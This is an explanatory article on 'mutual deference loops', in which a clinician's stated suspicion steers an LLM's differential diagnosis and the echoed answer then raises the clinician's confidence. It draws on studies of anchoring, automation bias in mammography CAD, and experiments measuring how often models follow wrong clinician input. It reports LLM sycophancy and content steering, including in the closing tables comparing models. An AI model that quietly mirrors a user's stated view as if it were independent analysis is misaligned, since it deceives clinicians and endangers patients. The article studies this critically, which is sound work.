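# Mutual deference between clinicians and AI in diagnosis

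## What is a mutual deference loop?

A mutual deference loop occurs when a clinician's view shifts an AI system's output and that output then strengthens the clinician's view. It can arise when doctors use AI to help with a diagnosis, especially when the AI is a large language model (LLM), which reads and writes text and so can take in a doctor's opinion along with the facts of the case. A matching second opinion is usually a good reason to be more confident, but in a loop the second opinion is partly a copy of the first, so the agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems.

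In an invented case, a 58-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with three days of cough, breathlessness and slight fever. Her chest X-ray shows a hazy patch at the base of the right lung. The doctor types the history and test results into an LLM, adds that this is probably pneumonia, and asks what else could explain the findings. The model returns a differential diagnosis, a list of possible conditions that is usually ranked. Pneumonia is first, with a paragraph of reasons. Pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in the arteries of the lung, is fifth and gets one line. The doctor, now surer, prescribes antibiotics and does not order a CT scan. The scan would have revealed a clot, and the patch on the X-ray is lung tissue that the clot has starved of blood. The same model would have ranked embolism second and recommended ruling it out if the doctor had entered the same facts without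 mentioning the suspected pneumonia.

Doctors do face this confusion. Kenig, Sigawi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of pulmonary embolism events in patients with suspected pneumonia*, reviewed 846 patients at one Jerusalem hospital who had signs of pneumonia and a CT scan of the lung arteries in 2021 or 2022. Of these, 106 (12.5%) had an embolism. Cough and fever were about equally common in patients with and without an embolism, and the blood markers they examined separated the two groups poorly. Doctors had selected these patients for the scan, so the share with an embolism among all people with suspected pneumonia is probably well below 12.5%.

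### The steps and their names

The doctor first thought of pneumonia, and an early answer can pull later judgements towards it. This effect is called anchoring, and it can occur without AI. *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) examined 108,019 emergency visits to US Veterans Affairs hospitals between 2011 and 2018 by patients with heart failure who were short of breath. In about 4% of visits, the triage nurse's note, written before the doctor saw the patient, mentioned heart failure as well as breathlessness. After adjustment for differences between the patients, doctors tested for pulmonary embolism in 8.8% of those visits, against 13.4% of the rest, and the tests they did order came about 15 minutes later. Yet the proportion of patients found to have an embolism within 30 days was nearly the same (1.2% and 1.1%). The mention of heart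 failure therefore seems to have influenced the doctors even though it was no guide to who had an embolism. However, the data are observational, and some patients may have told both the nurse and the doctor that their heart was giving them trouble again, which could also explain the difference in testing.

When the doctor in the invented case types the suspicion into the LLM, it becomes part of the input the model uses to generate its answer. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user's stated view whether or not that view is correct. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, distinguish it from content steering, which is the appearance of a clinician's diagnoses or plans in the model's supposedly separate analysis, beyond what the model would have produced alone. A model and a doctor will often list the same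 diseases without influencing each other, so isolating steering requires running the model without the clinician's input and comparing the results.

When a model openly agrees with a doctor, the doctor can at least see that it may be deferring. Lopez and colleagues point out that steered content is harder to spot, particularly when the user has told the model not to mimic the clinician and the answer is presented as the model's own differential. The woman's doctor sees a ranked list with reasons, but nothing on the screen shows which parts of it came from the suspicion the doctor typed.

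Something like anchoring occurs in models too, even when no clinician has offered an opinion. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) tested LLMs at five points in the conversation between a triage nurse and a patient, and found that what came after the patient's opening complaint did not improve the models' triage.

When the answer comes back to the doctor, automation bias can set in, which is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a study of pathologists working with AI, divides the resulting mistakes into commission errors, where the user adopts a wrong output, and omission errors, where the user misses something because the system did not flag it. The invented doctor makes some of each. Confirmation bias, the preference for information that fits what one already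 believes, adds to the effect. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that clinicians may scrutinise an AI output less thoroughly when it reinforces what they already suspect.

Researchers often measure automation bias by counting how many times a clinician drops a correct judgement for a wrong AI answer. That count would miss the woman with the clot, because her doctor was wrong from the start and never changed the diagnosis, but became more confident in it and less willing to keep looking.

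The last step is premature closure, ending the search for a diagnosis too early. Hunton, The and Ilgen (2026) argue in *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI* that a confidently phrased answer can make a clinician feel that the question is settled when the clinical uncertainty is as large as before. The unease that would normally prompt the clinician to slow down or ask for help then fades. Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 German trainees in general practice for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, and one described "a false sense of security" when the AI came up with the same idea as the trainee.

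A loop can occur even when the clinician is right. If the woman had had pneumonia, the same exchange would have made a correct doctor more confident and done no harm. Lopez and colleagues conclude that current LLMs "amplify both good and bad human reasoning", but the doctor cannot tell from the agreement alone which kind the LLM is amplifying.

### Why the model has to receive the clinician's opinion

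Long before LLMs, radiologists worked with computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks or scores suspicious findings on a medical image. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) describes such devices as using features extracted from the patient's radiological data and directing the clinician's attention to parts of an image. The radiologist may look at the marks during the reading or only after a first unaided look, but the marks are the same either way. A radiologist who is convinced that a shadow is harmless cannot tell this to a conventional CAD program, so influence runs only from the program to the radiologist, which is half of a loop.

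A little notation makes the condition exact. Let x stand for the patient's data, h for the clinician's first opinion and a for the AI's output. For conventional CAD, a = f(x). For an LLM that also receives the opinion, a = f(x, h). A loop is present when two things hold:

- changing h while keeping x fixed would change a, and
- the changed a makes the clinician surer of h.

Conventional CAD, by design, does not meet the first condition. An LLM may meet it in a given case, depending on the model, the wording and how clear-cut the findings are.

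The most obvious way for h to reach the model is through a chat message. Hunton and colleagues contrast older decision support, which gives a single static output such as a risk score, with LLMs, where the clinician's framing of the problem shapes the output. A model can also pick up a doctor's opinion from hospital text, which is full of them. For example, a doctor may write a referral asking the radiologist to confirm pneumonia, or a draft report may already name it.

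Models that take an image and text together can be influenced this way, and the text can outweigh the image. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, had models classify 1,000 chest X-ray studies as normal or abnormal. With matching text, GPT-5 was right 83% of the time. When the researchers swapped in text from a patient with the opposite diagnosis, its accuracy fell to 18%. There were only two possible answers, so GPT-5 gave the one the text pointed to in about four cases out of five. Swapping the X-ray and keeping the text lowered accuracy by one point, to 82%. Gemini 3 Pro's results were almost the same.

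Text had a strong effect only when it was relevant to the question. Adding five irrelevant older reports, on a knee or a brain for instance, lowered GPT-5's accuracy only from 86% to 84%. The text alone was enough for 83% accuracy, so relying on it was usually reasonable in this dataset. The conflicting text also came from other patients' records, which is a cruder contradiction than a doctor's mistaken hunch about the right patient. The experiment shows that text can influence a model's answer, but it doesn't measure how far models follow an opinion that a clinician states outright, which a later section covers.

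Earlier notes are a slower route, and the opinion in them may have come from an AI, because AI now writes part of the record as well as reading it. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) took the records of 300 hospital admissions, had one LLM add an unconfirmed diagnosis to an existing note, and had other LLMs summarize the hospital stay. With their main model, the planted diagnosis reappeared because of the edit in 24.6% of summaries when it often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it does not. It nearly always appeared as "possible" rather than confirmed. The usual quality scores for summaries did not reflect the difference.

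A clinician who checked 24 of the pairs thought only 14 of the planted diagnoses were unsupported by the record. Seven of those 14 carried over, and the clinician judged five of the seven likely to prompt needless tests or a change in treatment. The records were old and the planted text was synthetic, so these rates do not describe any hospital today. Still, the same mechanism could stretch a loop over days and several people. One doctor writes a passing suspicion in a note, an AI summary repeats it, and a second doctor who shares the suspicion takes the summary as support.

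### Over-reliance, shared error and justified updating

Doctor and machine can end up agreeing on a wrong answer in other ways, and small changes to the invented case bring them out.

Suppose the doctor has not yet settled on a diagnosis and enters only the facts, without mentioning any suspicion. The model ranks pneumonia first, and the doctor accepts it without much thought. This is one-way over-reliance, because the doctor defers to the model but the doctor's opinion has not influenced the model's answer. A better model would fix this problem, but in a loop it helps only if it is also not swayed by the doctor's opinion, which is a different skill from diagnosing well from the facts.

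Now suppose the doctor suspects pneumonia but doesn't tell the model, and the model ranks pneumonia first anyway. The X-ray patch and the fever have misled them both independently. Kenig and colleagues give reason to expect such cases, since pneumonia and embolism look so alike at the bedside. An observer couldn't distinguish this from a loop, because in both cases the doctor and the model agree on pneumonia. The only way to tell is to run the model a second time without the doctor's suspicion. If embolism ranks higher in the second run, the doctor's opinion had lowered its rank in the first.

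Justified updating is the hardest of these to separate from a loop, because growing surer after a second opinion is often exactly what a sensible person should do. If a colleague examines the woman without hearing the doctor's suspicion and also thinks of pneumonia, the doctor has gained real evidence, even though it happens to mislead on this occasion. Research on advice-taking has a measure for how far people move, the weight of advice. With I for the initial estimate, A for the advice and F for the final estimate,

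weight of advice = (F − I) / (A − I).

If a pathologist first estimates that 40% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, then sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50%, the pathologist has given the AI's estimate a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues note that moving about halfway is generally rational when the advice is well intentioned and independent of one's own first estimate, but that people on average move only about 30% of the way. Shifting towards an AI's answer is therefore not in itself a bias, and shifting too little is also a mistake.

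Weight of advice assumes that the advice is independent of the clinician's initial estimate. In a loop, this assumption fails because the advice has already shifted towards that estimate before the clinician sees it. In the extreme case, the advice (A) equals the initial estimate (I), so the denominator is zero and the weight of advice is undefined. The clinician then has no different estimate to move towards, and the influence of the advice shows up only as added certainty.

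A human colleague can also fail to meet this proviso. Someone who hears "probably pneumonia, don't you think?" before seeing the patient may well anchor on it. But colleagues also frown, ask awkward questions and disagree, and Hunton and colleagues worry that a private exchange with an LLM, which rarely challenges the clinician's reasoning, removes that check. An LLM that has already received the doctor's opinion can still give the doctor grounds for updating if it points to something verifiable, such as an overlooked test result, because the doctor can then rely on the result itself, regardless of how the LLM produced its ranking.

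### How widely clinicians use LLMs for diagnosis

AI use is common, though the figures depend heavily on who is asked and how. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) surveyed US physicians in January and February 2026. Of those who answered the question, 17% said they used AI for assistive diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. That category covers every kind of AI, including image software. It may leave out doctors who ask a chatbot a diagnostic question and think of it as looking something up; 39% reported using AI for summaries of research and standards of care.

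AI use is higher in surveys of clinicians who work on hospital wards. *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists* (Bagla, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the clinicians who look after inpatients at one large US hospital in August and September 2025. Of the 54 who replied, 36 used AI in clinical work, mostly OpenEvidence, an LLM-based tool for medical professionals. Thirty-one of the 36 used it to generate differential diagnoses, and 26 used it to confirm a diagnosis they already suspected. Most did so in fewer than a quarter of their encounters.

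Clinicians largely choose AI tools that they can tell their own opinion, such as LLMs. *Perceptions, knowledge and adoption of artificial intelligence in rheumatology*, a British survey of rheumatology professionals, found that 66% of respondents used LLMs, while only 2% used dedicated AI diagnostic tools.

Whether clinicians consult AI before or after forming their own assessment matters as much as how often they consult it. In 2026, Dreher and colleagues interviewed 17 trainees, nine of whom described using AI to check an assessment they had already made. One, working without a senior physician at hand, said that in such queries they "really just want it confirmed". A clinician who asks AI to confirm a diagnosis will usually have to name it.

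## How often do clinicians follow an AI that is wrong?

Mammography has supplied evidence on this question for more than twenty years. The FDA approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammograms in 1998, well before deep learning (software that learns from many examples which patterns matter) became the main method of image analysis. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, raised its payments for CAD in 2002. By 2008 radiologists used CAD on 74% of Medicare screening mammograms (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*).

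A radiologist using CAD can make an error of commission by acting on a false mark, or an error of omission by missing a cancer the program left unmarked. The programs place many false marks, which create many chances for errors of commission. In an optimistic scenario that Lehman and colleagues worked through, CAD helps find one extra cancer per 1,000 women screened but places between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks, nearly all of which the radiologist has to dismiss. A radiologist who dismisses that many marks may also come to treat an unmarked film as safe, which risks errors of omission.

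### Cancers that the software did not mark

*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) reports a study in which 20 British film readers examined 60 sets of mammograms together with the output of a CAD program. Half the sets came from women with cancer, and the researchers deliberately chose cancers that the program handled badly. It marked the right place in only 10 of the 30, marked the wrong place in 11, and marked nothing in 9. The readers missed so many cancers that the researchers could not tell whether CAD had misled them or the films were simply hard to read. The researchers then asked 19 other readers to examine the same films without CAD to find out.

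The table gives the percentage of correct decisions. A decision is correct if a woman with cancer is recalled for further tests or a woman without cancer is not.

| Type of case | Readers with CAD | Readers without CAD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancer, marked in the right place | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only elsewhere | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| Normal, with marks | 92% | 87% |
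| Normal, no marks | 94% | 88% |

The readers with CAD recalled fewer women in every row. Some of the difference may come from the readers themselves, since a group that was generally readier to recall could produce much of this table. The researchers thought of the second group only after seeing the first group's results and could not assign readers at random. Still, the gap is widest for cancers with no marks, as expected if missing marks reassured readers. Experienced readers later judged that six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on the films. Without those six, the figures for unmarked cancers were 33% with CAD and 54% without.

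Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers may have searched less carefully when they saw no marks, or may have noticed something odd and then dismissed it because the program had not marked it. Either would be understandable, because all 20 readers had used the program in an earlier trial where unmarked cases were usually normal. Each set of 60 films in that trial contained one or two unmarked cancers and between six and 11 unmarked normal cases. In the new set, nine of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers, and nobody had warned the readers. Of the ten readers who filled in a questionnaire afterwards, five thought the marks had been more useful than in the earlier trial.

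That earlier trial had 50 readers assess 180 cases, 60 of them cancers, once with CAD and once without. Its original analysis found no significant effect of CAD on average. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, went back to the data to see whether the average hid opposite effects. They scored the difficulty of each cancer as the share of readers who missed it without CAD, and the ability of each reader as

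ability = sensitivity + specificity − 1,

where sensitivity is the share of cancers the reader recalls and specificity is the share of normal cases the reader does not recall. Someone who recalls women at random scores 0 and a perfect reader scores 1. They then estimated how the chance of recalling a cancer changed with CAD for each combination of difficulty and ability.

The 44 less able readers did 1.6 percentage points better with CAD on the 45 easier cancers, most of which the program had marked. The six most able readers did 14.5 points worse with it on the 15 harder cancers (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7). Plausibly, the best readers had the most to lose because they could find difficult cancers that the program missed. But the second result comes from six people and 15 cancers, and the researchers chose the cutoffs after looking at the data. Readers selected for doing best without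 CAD are also likely to do a little worse the next time, with or without a computer. The researchers considered this and thought it had little influence.

In routine screening, radiologists performed about the same with and without computer-aided detection (CAD). Lehman and colleagues compared digital mammograms that American radiologists read between 2003 and 2009, 495,818 with CAD and 129,807 without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, specificity was about 91.5% either way, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 screenings in both groups. Among the 107 radiologists who read both ways, sensitivity was lower with CAD (83.3% against 89.6%). The researchers urge caution about this comparison because it is a subgroup analysis. It is also unbalanced, because the typical radiologist in the subgroup used CAD for 93% of readings.

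AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* described work from 2008 in which CAD raised the sensitivity of a single reader with only a small increase in recalls. It contrasted this with a 2007 finding in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that CAD had not improved accuracy at the sites using it. On balance, the large observational comparisons suggest that older CAD did little for accuracy in ordinary American practice. They cannot show how often radiologists missed a cancer because the software had not marked it, since that requires knowing what the reader would have done alone.

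### When the AI proposes a grade

Newer systems often offer a conclusion as well as marking a spot. The best-known experiment on wrong conclusions is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In it, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale on which 1 means negative and 5 means highly suggestive of cancer. A supposed AI system suggested a grade for each. Its suggestions were right for the first 10, which served as training, and the researchers made them wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

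| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The group sizes come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*. The inexperienced radiologists had read mammograms for an average of five months, and the very experienced ones for nearly 11 years. The inexperienced group rated the AI's accuracy at a median of nine out of 10 and their own grading skill at two. They were more likely than the others to follow the system when it suggested a grade that was too high, which could mean extra imaging or a biopsy for a healthy woman.

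A fall from 80% to 20% is startling, and it is easy to read it as the damage done by bad advice. The design doesn't support that reading, because none of the radiologists graded the mammograms without AI. Diagnostic Imaging lists this among the limitations that the researchers themselves acknowledged. The difference between the two columns mixes two effects:

accuracy with right advice − accuracy with wrong advice = gain from right advice + loss from wrong advice.

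If the inexperienced radiologists would have graded 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, right advice raised their accuracy by about 20 points and wrong advice lowered it by about 40. If they would have graded only 40% correctly, the gain was about 40 points and the loss about 20. The two columns also describe different mammograms, so if the 12 with wrong suggestions were harder, the AI didn't cause all of the gap.

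The experiment does show that the suggestions had a large influence at every level of experience, since case difficulty alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 60 points. It is also fairly good evidence that experience gives some protection against wrong suggestions. All three groups saw the same 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions and did about equally well when the suggestions were right, yet the most experienced radiologists got more than twice as many of the 12 correct as the least experienced. But the most experienced group had only five radiologists, and they may have been better at those particular mammograms anyway.

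A smaller experiment includes the comparison without AI that Dratsch's lacks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall, on 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. The AI's mistakes were false alarms, such as marking a harmless widening where a small artery branches off. On scans with a false alarm, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only seven with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones.

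This is the simplest form of commission, and the study measures the loss against the same readers' unaided readings of the same scans. The result agrees with Dratsch's on inexperienced readers but not on experts, who were not swayed by the marks here. Both results could be right because the tasks differ. A radiologist can look closely at a marked artery and decide whether it has an aneurysm, whereas assigning a BI-RADS grade means judging which category fits best, and the image may not settle that. Nine readers are also too few to rule out a modest effect on experts.

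### Wrong advice from a chatbot

Doctors who consult an LLM about a written case can skip its advice, argue with it or look things up elsewhere, which gives them more freedom than someone reading a scan with marks already on it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors, run in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and was free to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside ordinary references. Half the doctors got the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

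Three doctors who did not know the group assignments scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

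These averages cover all six cases, including the three where both groups had sound advice. If the whole effect came from the cases with flawed advice, the loss there was roughly twice as large, or about 28 points on the main score. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and NEJM Clinician, a journal digest for doctors, reports that about 70% of each group did so. The effect on doctors who read a flawed recommendation may therefore have been even larger.

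Like the mammography experiment, the trial had no group that worked without AI. It shows that doctors did worse with flawed advice than with good advice, but not whether they did worse than they would have with no advice. General training in AI, even training that covered critical evaluation, did not fully protect doctors from flawed advice. Because every doctor had been trained, the trial can't show whether the training helped at all. The same researchers went on to test warning cues, which a later section covers.

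### Anchoring, time pressure and confidence

The experiments described above compare averages, but Rosbach and colleagues recorded each of their 28 pathology experts' judgements before showing them the AI's answer, so they could count how often someone gave up a correct judgement. Each participant estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, waited at least two weeks, and then estimated again with a prediction from a working AI system on the screen. The errors were the system's own. It was accurate on about half the patches and substantially off on the rest, largely because some of the images came from datasets it had not been trained on.

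The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% tumour cells as the true figure. That threshold is the minimum for one common kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 assessments made with AI, a participant's first estimate was correct, but they then changed it to one on the wrong side, in agreement with the AI. This is the paper's 7% "automation bias rate". In 29 other assessments, the AI helped a participant move from a wrong estimate to a correct one.

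The 7% is a share of all assessments, including the many in which the AI was right or the participant had been wrong from the start. It would be higher as a share of the occasions when a correct expert faced a wrong AI. But the AI may not have caused every change, because the round with AI always came second, and experts who repeat a task after two weeks sometimes change their minds for no particular reason, especially when their first estimate was close to 25%. Alberdi and colleagues had the same problem with the British trial data. Readers changed their recall decision on about 28% of occasions between the readings with and without CAD, and nobody could say how much of this was due to the software and how much to ordinary inconsistency.

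The AI also made people more accurate overall, even though harmful switches across the 25% line outnumbered helpful ones. Without a time limit, the average distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 points to 11.7. Average accuracy could improve because most of the change in estimates happened well away from 25%, where an estimate can get much closer to the true percentage without crossing the line. A hospital that tracked only average error would have seen this improvement but missed the 38 cases.

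Participants moved their estimates a long way towards the AI's prediction. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the expert's own first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's prediction 0.44. Rosbach and colleagues treat this as anchoring, though as the previous section explained, moving about halfway towards independent advice can be sensible. The worrying result is that participants could not fully discount poor predictions, although these influenced them less.

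Half the images came with a 10-second countdown. Under time pressure, the weight given to the AI's prediction rose from 0.41 to 0.48. Harmful switches were no more frequent (19 of 280 in each condition), but the estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points, compared with 19.4 without the countdown. With only 19 cases in each condition, this difference is suggestive at most. A countdown is also an odd substitute for the pressure in a busy laboratory, which comes from the slides still waiting.

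Experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI a little less, as did those with more years in the job. But average confidence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 on a five-point scale when the AI was present, and experts were more confident in the AI-assisted judgements where they had relied on it more. A 2026 study of radiology residents, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, found something similar. When residents changed a grade after seeing AI output, they were about as likely to say it had pointed out something they'd overlooked as to say they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, as the doctor in the invented pneumonia case did, trust in the AI was the main reason.

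One remedy is to show users why the AI reached its answer so they can spot bad reasoning. Rosbach's participants still made 38 harmful switches when given explanations in the form of example images and outlines of the cells the system had detected. Because every AI prediction came with these explanations, the experiment can't show whether they helped.

### Who is responsible

Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested whether telling doctors that they carry the responsibility makes them check more carefully. Each of 96 physicians in China diagnosed 10 written cases, then saw a diagnosis and rationale from GPT-5.2 and could revise their own diagnosis if it differed. One group read that the doctor bore full responsibility, another read that responsibility was shared equally, and a third received reminders of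 accountability when doctor and AI disagreed. A control group got no such message.

With full responsibility, 59.6% of final diagnoses were correct, almost the same as the 59.2% in the control group. With equal responsibility, 49.6% were correct, a drop that could be due to chance, and the physicians' confidence matched their accuracy much less well. Reminders at the point of disagreement raised accuracy to 71.7%.

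The groups with equal responsibility and with reminders both agreed with the AI and revised their diagnoses more than the control group did, but one had the lowest accuracy and the other the highest. We can therefore learn little from the amount of reliance alone. It matters whether physicians change their minds in the right cases, and Liu and Wu did not separate the cases in which GPT-5.2 was wrong from those in which it was right. With only 24 physicians per group, the size of the benefit is also uncertain.

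Their successful reminder appeared only when the physician and the AI disagreed. When the two gave the same diagnosis, the physician went straight to the next case with no chance to revise. In a loop, both agree on the physician's mistake, so no reminder would appear.

### Correct advice that clinicians ignore

Clinicians can also rely on AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment in which professional radiologists sometimes received AI predictions and sometimes received contextual information about the patient that the AI did not have. The contextual information improved their performance, but on average the AI predictions did not. The researchers attribute the lack of improvement to radiologists giving the predictions too little weight and mistakenly treating them as statistically independent of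 their own information.

These mistakes can occur together. A radiologist who disagrees with the AI may adjust too little towards its assessment, and one who agrees with it may treat the agreement as independent evidence even though both judgements rest partly on the same image. In the 2023 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is best to give most cases to either a human or the AI alone, and only rarely to a human with AI assistance. Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author, told Radiology Today that radiologists sometimes defer too much to AI and "sometimes they discount valid AI findings", which Rajpurkar calls automation neglect.

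The pathologists fit this description too. They moved their estimates across the 25% threshold to agree with the AI in only 67 of 560 assessments, and Rosbach and colleagues note that the pathologists were reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their own, whether those suggestions were right or wrong.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) is the trial usually cited as evidence that clinicians under-rely on LLMs. In late 2023, the researchers randomised 50 US physicians to work through up to six difficult cases with either ordinary references or ordinary references plus GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (2 points, 95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% on the same cases.

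Some doctors may have seen and rejected answers as good as those that scored 92% when GPT-4 worked alone, but the trial does not show this. The researchers had refined their prompt over several rounds and given the model the complete case, while the physicians wrote whatever they liked, and 14 of the 50 had used the chatbot once or never. A short question about one lab result will not produce a full differential. Goh and colleagues suggest prompting as a possible explanation. The physicians' own suspicions might also have steered GPT-4 towards worse answers than it gave alone. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish between these possibilities.

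Over-reliance and under-reliance can both occur because clinicians often cannot tell which AI answers are good. A clinician who gives every suggestion a weight of one half will follow bad suggestions too much and good ones too little. Telling clinicians to trust AI less would reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

### Why planted errors may overstate the harm

None of the experiments with planted errors gives a rate that carries over to a hospital. The frequency with which an AI causes a clinician to abandon a correct answer is a product of three quantities:

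frequency = P(AI wrong) × P(clinician right alone, given that the AI is wrong) × P(clinician switches, given both).

Researchers who plant errors choose how often the AI is wrong, and they set the rate high so that a short session yields enough errors to study. Wrong suggestions made up 30% of the test cases in Dratsch's experiment and half the cases in the Pakistani trial's flawed-advice group. The CAD output in Alberdi's experiment missed two thirds of the cancers, about twice the proportion missed in the trial it followed. A high error rate can greatly reduce clinicians' overall accuracy. If the accuracy of Dratsch's inexperienced radiologists stayed the same for each type of suggestion, right or wrong, they would grade about 62% of mammograms correctly when 30% of suggestions are wrong, and about 77% when 5% are wrong.

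Planted errors may also inflate the second quantity. Real AI errors tend to fall on difficult cases, where the clinician might well have erred without the AI. Povyakalo and colleagues report that the CAD program and the readers tended to err on the same cases. A researcher who attaches wrong answers to cases that most doctors could solve therefore gives correct doctors more chances to be misled than a real system with the same error rate would.

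The third quantity could be higher or lower in practice than in the experiments. Clinicians who use a tool every day may learn where it fails, and they can examine the patient again or ask a colleague, which a participant with 75 minutes and six written cases cannot. They also face consequences for mistakes. But a system that is nearly always right gives people little reason to keep checking it, so they may be more likely to follow each of its rare errors than the experiments suggest. A system need not be that accurate for people to miss its failures, since several of Alberdi's readers thought a much worse set of marks was as good as the previous set or better. Heavy workloads could also make clinicians more likely to follow errors, if Rosbach's finding on time pressure holds outside a web experiment.

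Even when a clinician follows a wrong output, the patient may come to no harm, since a further test or another reader may catch the mistake. Screening trials measure outcomes after these checks. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomised nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported reading of their mammograms or to standard reading by two radiologists. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. If they had often missed cancers because the AI raised no concern, we would expect more cancers to surface between screening rounds, but slightly fewer did (1.55 per 1,000 with AI against 1.76 without, a difference compatible with chance). The trial measures only the net result, so some women may still have had a cancer missed through deference while a larger number benefited.

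LLMs have no comparable record. In a search updated in August 2026, Sánchez found only one randomised comparison of open-ended diagnosis with and without AI, Goh's study of 50 physicians working on written cases.

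## How often do AI models follow a clinician who is wrong?

A loop also requires the clinician to influence the model. Researchers test for this by running a model on the same case with and without a clinician's opinion. These experiments need no patients and few doctors, so they are large, and many date from 2026. Models range from hardly ever following a wrong opinion to almost always following it. The rate depends heavily on how difficult the question is and how the clinician expresses the opinion.

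### When the clinician has overlooked the right diagnosis

Lopez and colleagues took 61 case records that the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) published between January 2024 and January 2026, and cut each one off before the experts began to discuss it. They gave the cases to eight models. Several of these have a setting for how much step-by-step reasoning the model does before it answers, so the eight models made 21 configurations. Each configuration worked through every case 20 times under each of three conditions:

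- **Alone:** the model received only the case.
- **Expert reasoning:** the model also received a clinician's list of possible diagnoses, which included the correct one, and a set of sensible next steps.
- **Misleading reasoning:** the list was the same except that the correct diagnosis was missing, and the next steps were ones that an inexperienced clinician might plausibly propose.

Whenever a clinician's opinion was present, the researchers instructed the model to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

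The models moved towards the clinician anyway. Working alone, they listed at least three of the expert's diagnoses in 65.8% of runs, which is about the overlap to expect from two competent parties considering the same patient. When given the expert's list, they did so in 93.5% of runs. For next steps, the share of runs with at least three matches rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. These increases are what the first section defined as content steering. A later section covers a study by Lopez and colleagues, who also found such shifts when they gave GPT-4o the opinions of real doctors from an earlier trial.

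Expert reasoning helped every configuration, raising the share of runs in which the model's list included the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points. It's hard to tell how much of this gain came from better reasoning, because the expert's list included the correct diagnosis and a model could have gained by copying it. Misleading reasoning lowered the share by an average of 5.4 points, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 configurations. The effect varied widely between models.

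| Model | Change in finding the correct diagnosis after misleading reasoning (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | −29.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −17.2 |
| Qwen3 80B, without reasoning | −11.7 |
| Qwen3 80B, with reasoning | −3.9 |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | −10.4 |
| GPT-5, higher reasoning settings | −1.7 to −4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, all settings | −1.6 to −4.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, both settings | −0.7 to +0.2 |

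Misleading reasoning affected even Gemini 3 Pro. In all 21 configurations, it made the correct diagnosis less likely to appear among the model's first three. The doctor in the invented pneumonia case would have found this kind of harm the hardest to notice, because the clot was still on the list, but lower down.

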